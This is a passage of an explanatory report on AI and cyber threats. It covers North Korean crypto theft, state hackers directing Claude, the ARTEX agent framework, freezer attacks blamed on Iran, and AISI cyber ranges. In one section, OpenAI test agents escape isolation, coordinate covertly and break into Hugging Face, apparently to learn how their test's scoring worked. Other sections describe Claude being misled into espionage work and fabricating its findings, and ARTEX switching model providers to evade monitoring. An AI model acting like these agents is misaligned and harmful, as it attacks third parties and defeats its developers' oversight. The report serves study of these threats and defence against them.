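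In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. A year later the team estimated that North Korea had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025. Its members can share intelligence without Russia's permission, which probably makes some of its reports better than the panel's. But the team has no UN mandate. China and Russia, the neighbours through which North Korea does most of its trade, are not members and can dismiss its reports as Western opinion.

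The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, also keeps North Korea on its blacklist. It asks governments to take countermeasures against countries on the list, such as closing their banks' branches and ending arrangements for banks to make payments for each other. The FATF cannot fine anyone, but it has influence because banks everywhere need access to dollars and euros and would rather lose North Korean business than that access.

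These rules have worked fairly well at banks, which may be one reason North Korea steals cryptocurrency. It once raised money by smuggling cigarettes and forging dollar bills. It can't open a bank account, and cryptocurrency doesn't require one. Sanctions are not the whole explanation, since the growth of exchanges with billions of dollars in online wallets would have attracted thieves anyway, but they did nothing to make those wallets safer. FATF has asked governments since 2019 to make exchanges check their customers as banks do, and many governments have been slow to enforce this.

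### How much of the money pays for weapons

North Korea already has nuclear weapons, so it mostly needs money and parts from abroad. A theft that provides them could increase the nuclear danger without a chatbot explaining any physics, and a filter like Anthropic's would have nothing to detect.

Cyber theft and other illicit finance may fund about 40% of North Korea's weapons of mass destruction programmes, according to the usual estimate. The UN panel published this figure in 2024, shortly before its mandate ended, but took it from a member government and did not show how that government had calculated it. American officials had earlier put the share at up to a third, and then about half, for the missile programme. These figures probably reflect real intelligence, but outsiders can't check them.

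Such an estimate requires knowing how much North Korea stole, how much of that it spent, and what its weapons cost. Analysts can estimate the amount stolen fairly well from the public ledger. Fortune reports that the security company CrowdStrike counted $2.02 billion in 2025, up 51% from the year before. The amount spent is much harder to estimate, because launderers take a cut and some of the money sits untouched for years. The cost of the weapons is a state secret, and North Korea pays its engineers and soldiers in a currency that has little value abroad.

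Suppose North Korea turned half of its 2025 haul into about $1 billion it could spend, and spent all of it on weapons. Theft would have paid for 40% of its weapons programmes if they cost $2.5 billion a year, or 20% if they cost $5 billion. Only the size of the haul is a real figure, and the rest are assumptions. Nor can anyone say which weapons the stolen money paid for, since even stolen money spent on fuel for hospitals frees other money for the army.

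The Binance theft is so large that the exact share matters less. Infobae, drawing on Reuters, puts the theft at about a sixth of North Korea's estimated annual economic output, and The Straits Times puts it at nearly a fifth. Using the lower figure, the money that nobody has frozen is worth about 9% of output. Adam Farrar, a former American official now at Bloomberg Economics, thinks North Korea now seems to have enough for conventional forces too, including ships and drones. To buy these, it has to convert the stolen cryptocurrency into a form of payment that suppliers such as shipyards will accept.

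### What enforcement recovered

Tether, Circle and other companies helped freeze close to $3 billion within a day, and the US Secret Service says it identified and froze some of the funds within minutes. Binance puts the amount frozen or intercepted at about $2.85 billion, a figure that Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026) describes as provisional.

On 12 November the Justice Department announced that a court had authorised it to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion. This was part of the money already frozen, according to The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026). The order mattered because a freeze only stops coins from moving, while a court can eventually transfer them to their owner. On 23 November prosecutors filed a claim to forfeit more than $1.1 billion in USDC, according to Texas Border Business'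 *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*.

None of this required North Korea's consent or any arrests, but it did require a company, Circle, with the technical power to stop the money and a reason to obey an American court. No company controls ether, which may be why the thieves converted most of what they could into it. Similarly, a company can cut an attacker off from a hosted AI model, but not from an open-weight one.

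The FBI also asked the operators of THORChain, a service for swapping one currency for another, to block the thieves' addresses. About a hundred computers in many countries jointly run the service, which, according to its website, neither checks customers' identities nor "censors" transactions. Howcroft reports in *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* that more than $600 million of the stolen money has passed through THORChain, though Elliptic warns that this figure may count some funds twice. Another $342 million went through a service that combines many people's bitcoin into one transaction to hide where each coin came from.

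Chad Barraford, a co-founder of THORChain, argues that closing it would hurt honest users and barely inconvenience criminals, who would use another service. TRM Labs estimates that THORChain earned up to $1 million in fees from the stolen funds, so he is not a neutral judge, but he is probably right that some of the business would move to another service. Closing THORChain would still help if the replacements were smaller or slower, because it is difficult to move billions of dollars through a small service unnoticed.

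After mixing the coins, the launderers still have to sell them, often to a private broker who pays in ordinary money. In 2020 the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Complaint to Forfeit 280 Cryptocurrency Accounts* described how North Korean hackers had laundered the proceeds of earlier thefts through traders in China. An American court can seize coins from an American company much more easily than it can act against a broker in China, where it would need the Chinese authorities' help.

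Even companies that regulators can reach do not always follow the rules. Binance pleaded guilty in the United States in 2023 to operating without basic safeguards against money laundering, and promised to improve. Reporters at ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, found that it did not. Trump pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, in October 2025. A government that wants to stop a foreign state by regulating intermediaries has to be willing to punish them, including large and well-connected ones.

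By late November the thieves had spread the money across more than 27,000 wallets in about 90,000 transactions, and Elliptic believed they had not yet cashed most of it. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs expects the laundering to take months or years, and says the thieves don't have to extract much for the theft to be worthwhile. If the authorities froze or blocked 90% of the remaining $3.45 billion, North Korea would still get about $345 million, more than the entire DMM theft, for a few months' work by a team of perhaps only a dozen.

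## State-backed hackers using commercial AI models, 2025 and 2026

Outsiders don't know which AI models the Binance thieves used, if any. Investigators can learn much more when attackers use a hosted model. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign in which its model Claude carried out most of the operation. A year later the FBI and Microsoft were warning about ARTEX, a free program that attackers can connect to almost any model, so it is much harder for one developer to stop them by closing accounts.

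### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. It spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, closing the group's accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

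The hackers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, inside their own framework. They relied mostly on free security-testing tools, which the agent operated in place of a person. They got Claude to cooperate by misleading it about the purpose of the work.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. The human operators chose the targets and later decided whether to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and which data to take.

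The operator spent little time on these decisions. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. At those rates, one person could in theory supervise roughly 18 to 30 such jobs at once.

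The real number was probably lower, because someone had to check Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Claude's reported 80 to 90% share of the work is a poor measure of how much it helped the hackers. Anthropic doesn't say how it counted the work, and an ordinary scanning program also sends nearly all the requests in its part of an attack. A better measure would be how many extra hackers the group would have needed without Claude. A state-backed group can usually hire them, so Claude may have saved the group labour without letting it do anything new.

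### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Security researchers complained that they could not check Anthropic's account. A company that reports an attack normally publishes indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file signatures that others can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none, and it did not explain how it had concluded that the Chinese state was responsible. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without verifiable evidence.

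Others doubted the claims themselves. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he didn't believe attackers could get models to comply so readily when the models often refuse other people's requests or handle them badly. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious" studies to scare people into regulating open models out of existence. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* pointed out a month later that attacks still needed specialised tools, human operators or a way to trick the model.

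Anthropic answered only some of this. It said it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, which may have let the victims check its findings but did not help anyone else do so. It partly answered Tentler by admitting that Claude made things up, since this means the model was less obedient and reliable than the headline figure suggests. Anthropic also corrected its summary the day after publishing it, changing Claude's reported activity from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second.

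Anthropic also defended selling a model that can do this, arguing that defenders need the same abilities. It said its investigators had used Claude to analyse the data from this case. That is true but incomplete, since Anthropic makes money from both the model and the demand for AI defences.

Anthropic's later work is easier to check. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, includes indicators of compromise for several campaigns and links a Russian espionage group to one that other investigators had already described. Microsoft had published its own account of one of that group's methods in July. Nothing comparable is public for GTG-1002, so its attribution to China still depends on Anthropic's claim alone.

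### From spies to students and activists

The September report covers misuse that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The Russian group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. If a security product detected its malware, the group's agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. Defenders used to gain some time by publishing a way to detect a tool, because the attackers then had to build another.

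Another group consisted of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates at a university in Hunan. They targeted about 50 organisations and set agents to search around the clock for flaws in security and network products. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A third case involved one French-speaking activist, who broke into at least 14 of 42 political, media and related organisations.

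The activist is a better example of uplift than GTG-1002, because one person did what would previously have taken a team. Anthropic concludes that state-backed and other attackers now differ mainly in their goals and much less in skill. That probably goes too far, because Anthropic chose these cases for being notable and admits that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. States can also still protect their hackers from arrest, an advantage that AI models can't give other attackers.

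### ARTEX and the figure of 2,250

ARTEX is a program for penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026. It contains no AI model, so the user connects it to one and sets a goal. One agent plans each step, others carry it out with existing testing tools, and the planner uses their results to choose the next one. ARTEX mainly makes existing methods of attack faster. It introduces no new ones, as Microsoft emphasised in an analysis that Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) summarises.

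On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework, since at least August against financial services, government, technology, defence, semiconductor, energy, health care, manufacturing, telecommunications and legal organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). Some intrusions went from first targeting to administrator-level access in less than three hours. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026) traces that figure to Microsoft's data, so the FBI's warning does not independently confirm it. The FBI did not blame any government or give a total number of victims.

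In October, Microsoft said that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations since September. Most attempts failed, but the group gained lasting, high-level access at "many" organisations, according to CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says*. Beijing regularly denies carrying out or condoning such thefts.

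Storm-0940's best-known victim was ConnectWise, an American software company whose Cloud Backup service copies customers' Microsoft 365 email and files. The service needs wide access to each customer's tenant, the part of Microsoft's cloud that belongs to one organisation. The hackers obtained the service's own credentials and could then try them on the tenant of every customer that had installed the service.

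The hackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants. Many people have mistaken this for the number of break-ins. The headline of Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026), for example, says that the hackers breached more than 2,250 companies. The FBI added to the confusion. Its notice, according to Infosecurity Magazine, said the compromise enabled "access to" the tenants, but an FBI statement four days later, quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), referred to "attempted authentication".

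The security company Huntress first confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants. A day later it had found almost 1,000 with sign-in activity from the attackers' address, and more than 300 of the sign-ins had succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. Each tenant is an organisation, and some may have thousands of employees. A successful sign-in doesn't show that the attackers took anything, Microsoft says in a passage quoted by The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026). iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) reports that ConnectWise can't tell whether they did, because it can't see into its customers' tenants.

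AI's role in the break-in is less clear than headlines suggest. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports that Storm-0940's automated password guessing produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins and no successful ones in the days before the ConnectWise attack came to light. The hackers got in with stolen credentials, and nobody has said publicly how they stole them. Huntress thought the sweep through the tenants looked like a script working down a list, which doesn't need a language model. AI agents may have helped more after the break-in, when the hackers had to explore unfamiliar systems and arrange a way to return.

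Most targets have escaped in other campaigns too:

| Campaign | AI used | Organisations or systems targeted | Known break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Claude | about 30 | "a handful" |
| French-speaking activist, 2026 | Claude | 42 | at least 14 |
| Chinese-speaking attacker, August 2026 | DeepSeek | 460 | 3 |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, 2026 | Models connected to ARTEX | more than 200 | at least 9 |

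The DeepSeek figures come from IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026). The Vapor Panda figures come from the security company CrowdStrike, as reported in iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). Investigators don't all count targets the same way, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) also cites CrowdStrike but gives a far higher count for Vapor Panda, about 140 breached targets in 11 days.

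A success rate below 1%, as in the DeepSeek campaign, would be too low for a team that had to work on each target by hand. It may be high enough for an attacker whose agents can try 460 targets with little help from him, especially if he doesn't care which ones he gets into. Such automation is less useful to a spy who needs the files of one particular ministry.

### Why bans work less well against a framework

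GTG-1002 had built its operation around Claude, so when Anthropic closed the group's accounts, it had to open new ones or adapt its framework to another company's model. An ARTEX user can switch to another company's model just by changing a setting. The program can also be set to switch providers or accounts automatically when the first reaches its usage limit, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* (2026). Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) reports that Microsoft therefore warns that no single provider's safeguards limit what ARTEX does and no single company's records show all of its activity.

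Spreading the work also makes an attack harder to recognise. Imagine that a provider needs to see 20 suspicious tasks before it can tell an attacker from a legitimate tester. An attacker with 60 tasks who divides them equally among four providers shows each one only 15, so none of them acts. If the four had pooled what they saw, they would have caught him a third of the way through. (The numbers are invented, and real providers don't use so simple a rule.)

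Attackers can also steal data before an AI company bans them, so a ban that comes days later can protect only later victims. Anthropic took ten days to map the GTG-1002 campaign, while some ARTEX users have gained privileged access in under three hours. In one case, an agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for leaked secrets to taking data from a company's cloud store of keys.

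The FBI found that most of the attackers' ARTEX installations it examined used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. It attributed this to the models' ability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when the user presents the work as testing. Anthropic's and OpenAI's controls may drive some attackers away, but price alone could explain the choice. Attackers can also turn to open-weight models. Some still prefer an American product. The attacker who stole data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions combined ARTEX with Claude Code.

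Removing ARTEX itself did little good. Its developer withdrew the code on 8 October, saying he had meant it only for authorised tests. By late November the security company Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026). ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, says it owns ARTEX and sells a commercial version, though Microsoft does not connect it with the attacks. Microsoft names six groups that use the framework, including two North Korean groups and Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that broke into at least eight American telecommunications companies.

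But an agent has to send its work to a model, and the attacker may not know who runs that model. Amazon set up decoys that imitated AI services, and between 3 October and 5 November ARTEX agents sent the decoys records of their own campaigns. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) notes that Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. That caution is sensible, because Claude often exaggerated its results when working for GTG-1002.

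Victims can also detect ARTEX without help from a model provider, because it sends bursts of requests much faster than a person could. Britain's NCSC says such tools "trade stealth for speed", though it expects this may change once someone builds a quieter tool.

### What a provider can still control

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. In 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for government identification before giving their software access to some of its models. An attacker can avoid such a check by stealing a customer's API key, the secret code that connects the customer's software to a model. The attacker can then use the model for free, and the activity appears under the customer's name. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys. In the largest ARTEX campaign that Amazon saw, the attackers used stolen keys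 to run their search for more keys. Anthropic says that the keys in its cases came from customers' systems, not its own, so stricter checks on new customers would not have helped. Spending limits and alerts about unusual use might have helped.

Regional bans have a similar weakness. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies elsewhere with majority Chinese ownership. The ban works on businesses that want a lawful contract, but the operators of GTG-1002 were using Claude that same month. Foreign users can hide their location with a virtual private network (a service that routes their traffic through another country), register with a foreign phone number, or buy access from a reseller.

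Resellers can cheat their customers, though. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold customers cheap access to "Claude", gave them a different model, and stole their Anthropic credentials. A regional ban also lets a provider close an account for being used from a banned country, without having to prove an attack. The ban makes access less convenient and less reliable for a foreign intelligence service, but does not prevent it.

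Monitoring is more useful because it tracks what people do with the model, whoever they say they are. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Nobody knows what share of attackers this was, because the count excludes those Anthropic missed. False alarms are also harder to avoid than with the nuclear filter, since a legitimate security tester may make the same request as a spy. If the spy uses a reseller, his requests arrive mixed with those of many other customers, and closing the account cuts them all off.

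Tiered access means giving the strongest cyber features only to customers the provider has vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In its September report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models, the most capable it sells. This is encouraging, but it covers only what Anthropic could detect. Attackers have started to target companies that might have special access. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies over roughly four days, partly to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, and failed. Tiered access is probably the hardest control to get around, because a provider can watch a few hundred vetted customers far more closely than millions of ordinary ones, but it also shuts out many defenders.

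Companies can make up for some of what each one cannot see by sharing threat reports. Google said on 30 October that it had found ARTEX and two similar frameworks while investigating break-ins, according to Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*. Anthropic and Microsoft agree that attackers are mostly speeding up familiar methods, and OpenAI said much the same in its October 2025 threat report. Other defenders can search for the addresses and files in these reports, but attackers change those quickly, so descriptions of behaviour stay useful for longer. A provider can do more by privately telling its rivals about a stolen key or a suspicious customer, because the attacker may be about to move to one of them.

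Information sharing works only among companies that take part. Even if American developers shared everything, voluntarily or because a law required it, they would not see what happens on DeepSeek's service or on a copy of its model running on the attacker's own computer.

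## Power, water and refrigeration: attacks on physical infrastructure

The hackers who used Claude and ARTEX mostly wanted data, but an attack on infrastructure can also interfere with the machines themselves. In the autumn of 2026, hackers interfered with supermarket freezers across Europe, and France blamed Iran for the first and larger wave of attacks.

### Supermarket freezers at 50°C

Commercial freezers periodically heat up to melt the frost inside. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers changed the defrost settings at about 700 French sites so that the equipment heated up, according to CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a report by the French government's cyber security services. Most of the sites were supermarkets, but they also included small butchers, an abattoir and food factories. Gulf News' *France blames Iran for last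 month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* reports that temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours.

At least 15 fires broke out. At a supermarket near Bordeaux, the heat set off the sprinklers, which flooded the stock room. ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* quotes the manager, who thinks the attack began at about 11 p.m. but learned of it only at 4 a.m., when a delivery driver saw the water.

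Other shops lost little. Jeremy Beziaud, who manages a supermarket in Normandy, threw away €3,000 of food and had his equipment running again the same day, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. The head of the Intermarché chain estimated the national losses at tens of millions of euros in a single day. Even €20 million would be about €29,000 per site, nearly ten times what Beziaud threw away. Larger shops, repairs and lost sales could explain the gap, but the national figure was an early estimate by one of the victims.

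The hackers did not need much skill. Contractors monitor shops' fridges through internet-connected controllers. Danfoss, the Danish company that made many of the affected controllers, said most were so old that it no longer issued updates for them. Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the French security company Synacktiv, says in Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this". He adds that on some systems a technician has to update each device with a USB stick, which helps explain why owners put off updates.

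On 2 November a second wave reached at least nine other countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (2026). *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports that more than 50 of the shops were in Belgium. Staff at French blood banks had to move some of the stored blood to other refrigerators.

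*Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (Zorz, 2026) traces both waves to old, unpatched controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. Sabcobel, a Belgian refrigeration company, had begun securing its installations after the October attack, but *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe forcing food disposal* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that about 10% were still not fixed three weeks later, including some in the shops the hackers hit.

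### The case against Iran, and the missing evidence of AI

On 9 November the French government attributed the October attack to Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Prosecutors said the attackers had used Farsi and internet addresses linked to devices in Iran. A careful impostor could fake both, but the unit also has a record of such attacks. According to CERT-FR, the unit claimed responsibility for a campaign against Israeli-made industrial controllers in 2023 and another in spring 2026 that included Israeli refrigeration equipment. Iran routinely denies carrying out cyber attacks. The French finding does not cover the November wave.

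France's foreign ministry says Iran had subscribed to the United Nations framework for responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, according to Yeni Şafak's *French intelligence blames Iran for supermarket refrigeration cyberattack*. Under the framework, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure. If the attribution is right, Iran broke a rule it had accepted, but the framework's norms are voluntary and carry no penalty. France summoned the Iranian ambassador, sought arrest warrants and proposed European sanctions. These measures are unlikely to worry a government that has been at war with the United States and Israel since February and was already under heavy sanctions.

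There is no public evidence that AI agents took part in the refrigerator hacks. France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, ruled out a sophisticated attack and blamed basic security failings, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés*. The Straits Times' *French officials suspect Iran is behind refrigerator hacks, sources say* mentions AI only as one of several things people speculated about before France named Iran.

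AI could have made the work cheaper. Claroty, an industrial security company, had found flaws in Danfoss equipment before the attack. UA.News' *Cyberattack raised refrigerator temperatures in French supermarkets*, which discusses how AI may speed up attacks, reports that Claroty reproduced those flaws in 28 minutes for $6. But Claroty already knew what to look for. It had found the flaws in a current Danfoss model, and Hindustan Times' *Cyberattack targets refrigerators at French supermarkets* notes that nobody has linked that model to the French attack. Shahid Kaveh was also attacking industrial controllers in 2023, before AI agents were much use to hackers.

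A law on AI developers would therefore probably not have saved the freezers, but a law on equipment might have. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to provide security updates for most connected products they sell from December 2027, normally for at least five years. The Act doesn't depend on Iran obeying it, because it binds the companies that make the equipment. But it mostly leaves out products already on the market, such as the old controllers the hackers used.

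### Why a plant is harder to attack than an office

An industrial control system consists of the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and refrigeration. Sensors measure temperature, pressure or voltage, and a controller compares each reading with a setting and opens a valve or starts a motor as needed. Operators watch the process on a screen. An attacker on an office network can do harm by copying or encrypting files, which are much the same in every company. To damage a plant, an attacker has to make a machine operate in a harmful way for long enough to cause the damage.

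Attacking physical infrastructure usually takes specialist knowledge. A controller may be twenty years old and run a program that an engineer wrote for one site. Even an attacker who can read the program has to understand the physical process it controls. If the valves are listed only by number, the attacker can't tell from the list which one matters or what happens downstream when it closes.

Plants also have safety devices that work independently of the normal controls. A mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever commands the computer sends. If the computers fail altogether, staff can often run the equipment by hand.

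Some attackers have targeted the safety devices themselves. In 2017, hackers broke into the emergency shutdown system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Their software, known as Triton, contained a mistake that triggered the shutdown, so the plant stopped safely and investigators discovered the intrusion. An AI agent could easily make a similar mistake. Claude's errors only delayed GTG-1002, but an error in a plant might set off an alarm.

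French supermarkets had few of these protections. The hackers could reach the controllers directly, hundreds of shops used the same models, and the controllers already had a function for heating the freezers. The hackers needed no engineering training to know that 50°C would spoil meat. CERT-FR links the attack to the targeting of several devices at small French hydroelectric plants, where the effects were moderate.

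AI may help attackers most by letting them learn many kinds of equipment quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker wants to disrupt 1,000 waterworks that use 50 kinds of controller, and a human team needs two weeks to learn each kind. The preparation would take nearly two years. If an AI agent could learn each kind from its manuals in a day, it would take less than two months. Differences between sites have protected infrastructure from attacks on many places at once, and AI could weaken that protection even if it never helped anyone destroy a well-defended plant.

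### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian blackout

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, shows how much work a precise attack can take. The United States and Israel reportedly built it to damage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, although neither has officially admitted it. The security company Symantec estimated that the code alone took five to ten developers about six months. It used four zero-day vulnerabilities, when malware rarely used even one.

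Stuxnet's developers also needed to know how the Natanz plant arranged and controlled its centrifuges. According to American press reports, they tested the malware on centrifuges of the same type, some of which Libya had handed over when it gave up its nuclear programme. At Natanz, Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months and kept enriching uranium. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years, a short one for one of the most elaborate cyber attacks ever discovered.

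The attack on Ukraine's power grid on 23 December 2015 was less elaborate, but it also took months to prepare. The hackers had sent infected email attachments to staff at three regional electricity companies at least six months earlier. They then explored the networks, stole engineers' remote-login passwords and prepared for each company's equipment. On the day, they opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the blackout.

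Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours, although the companies had to run parts of the grid manually for months. In 2020, US prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence over this and other attacks.

A good AI agent could probably have shortened preparation for the Ukrainian attack a lot, because much of the work was writing convincing emails and exploring office computers. It would have helped less with Stuxnet, whose developers needed centrifuges to test on and secret information about one plant. AI would not have stopped the victim from repairing the damage in either case. A grid with fewer engineers and no manual switches would have taken longer to recover than Ukraine's did.

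### The UK institute's simulated attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how far AI agents can get through a cyberattack on their own. It tests them on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without hurting anyone. One imitates a company's office network, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

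Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to chosen partners, was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. A later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The improvement may not be real, because with so few attempts, two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large about 37% of the time.

In AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system takes seven steps. The best models of early 2026 completed fewer than two on average. The first version of Mythos Preview did not finish either, but it got stuck in the part of the range that resembles an office network, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The later version finished in 3 of 10 attempts, so specialised equipment no longer always stops the best models, at least in a simulation.

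AISI's ranges have no active defenders, meaning staff who notice an intruder and throw him out, and a model loses nothing by setting off an alert. This matters a great deal for a model that often fails. With a 30% chance of success and five free attempts, an attacker would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. Now suppose that defenders notice half of the failures and shut him out for good. Even with unlimited attempts, his chance of ever succeeding would then be only 46%. (The 50% is invented, and the calculation treats the attempts as independent.)

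A simulated plant also can't reproduce every worn valve, undocumented repair and suspicious engineer at a real one. These would usually make the attacker's job harder. But some real sites are much easier to attack than the ranges, such as a French freezer that took fewer than 32 steps to reach.

### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the network of a real company, Hugging Face, despite its security staff. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. It disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability.

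METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the agents' behaviour. It reported in August that about 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

No hostile state, criminal or customer was misusing the model, so the case doesn't show how often attackers get hold of such agents. But it is strong evidence of what the agents can do, because the usual objection to simulations, that they have no defenders, doesn't apply to it. It also shows that a developer may be slow to notice what its own agents are doing.

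The incident made other accidents seem plausible. After the French attack, Varun Chandrasekaran, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, suggested that an AI laboratory's experiment might have been responsible, according to Rediff's *Cyberattacks result in food spoilage across European supermarkets*. He compared the attack with OpenAI's breach of an Australian health department website. The French findings about Iran make that explanation unlikely.

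The break-in at Hugging Face is weaker evidence about power stations because the company works in software, where these models are strongest, and does not run turbines. OpenAI could also run 1,200 agents at once on its own computers, while most attackers would have to pay for or steal that much computing. The relevant safeguard is a requirement that developers properly isolate dangerous tests, since rules against hostile users would not have helped here. A government can enforce that requirement on companies within its borders.

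### Ransomware and the NCSC's forecast

Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. In its annual review of November 2026, Britain's NCSC forecast that by 2028 someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the country's critical national infrastructure. The British definition of such infrastructure includes food, health and finance as well as energy and transport (Milmo, 2026, *AI-powered malware ‘highly likely’ to be used to hack UK infrastructure*).

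The NCSC rated this "highly likely", which means a probability of roughly 80 to 90% on the British government's scale. A single attack on one organisation would make the forecast come true, even if it encrypted only office files. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose infrastructure operators suffer 20 ransomware attacks a year and 5% of these involve AI-powered malware. The chance of at least one such attack in two years would be 87%, although 95% of attacks would not involve such malware. The forecast is about whether criminals will use AI, and it includes no probability of a blackout.

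An attack on office computers can stop physical services, even if the attackers know nothing about industrial equipment. In May 2021, ransomware infected the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline down itself, partly because it feared the infection would spread to the control systems. The pipeline stayed shut for about six days, drivers queued for petrol, and the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

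The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, gave a more urgent warning alongside the review, saying there was a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents within months because AI can find weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long. He cited the attacks on fridges as a reason to spend more on security. That is fair, since they show that neglected equipment can be attacked even without AI.

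### Chinese access to American networks

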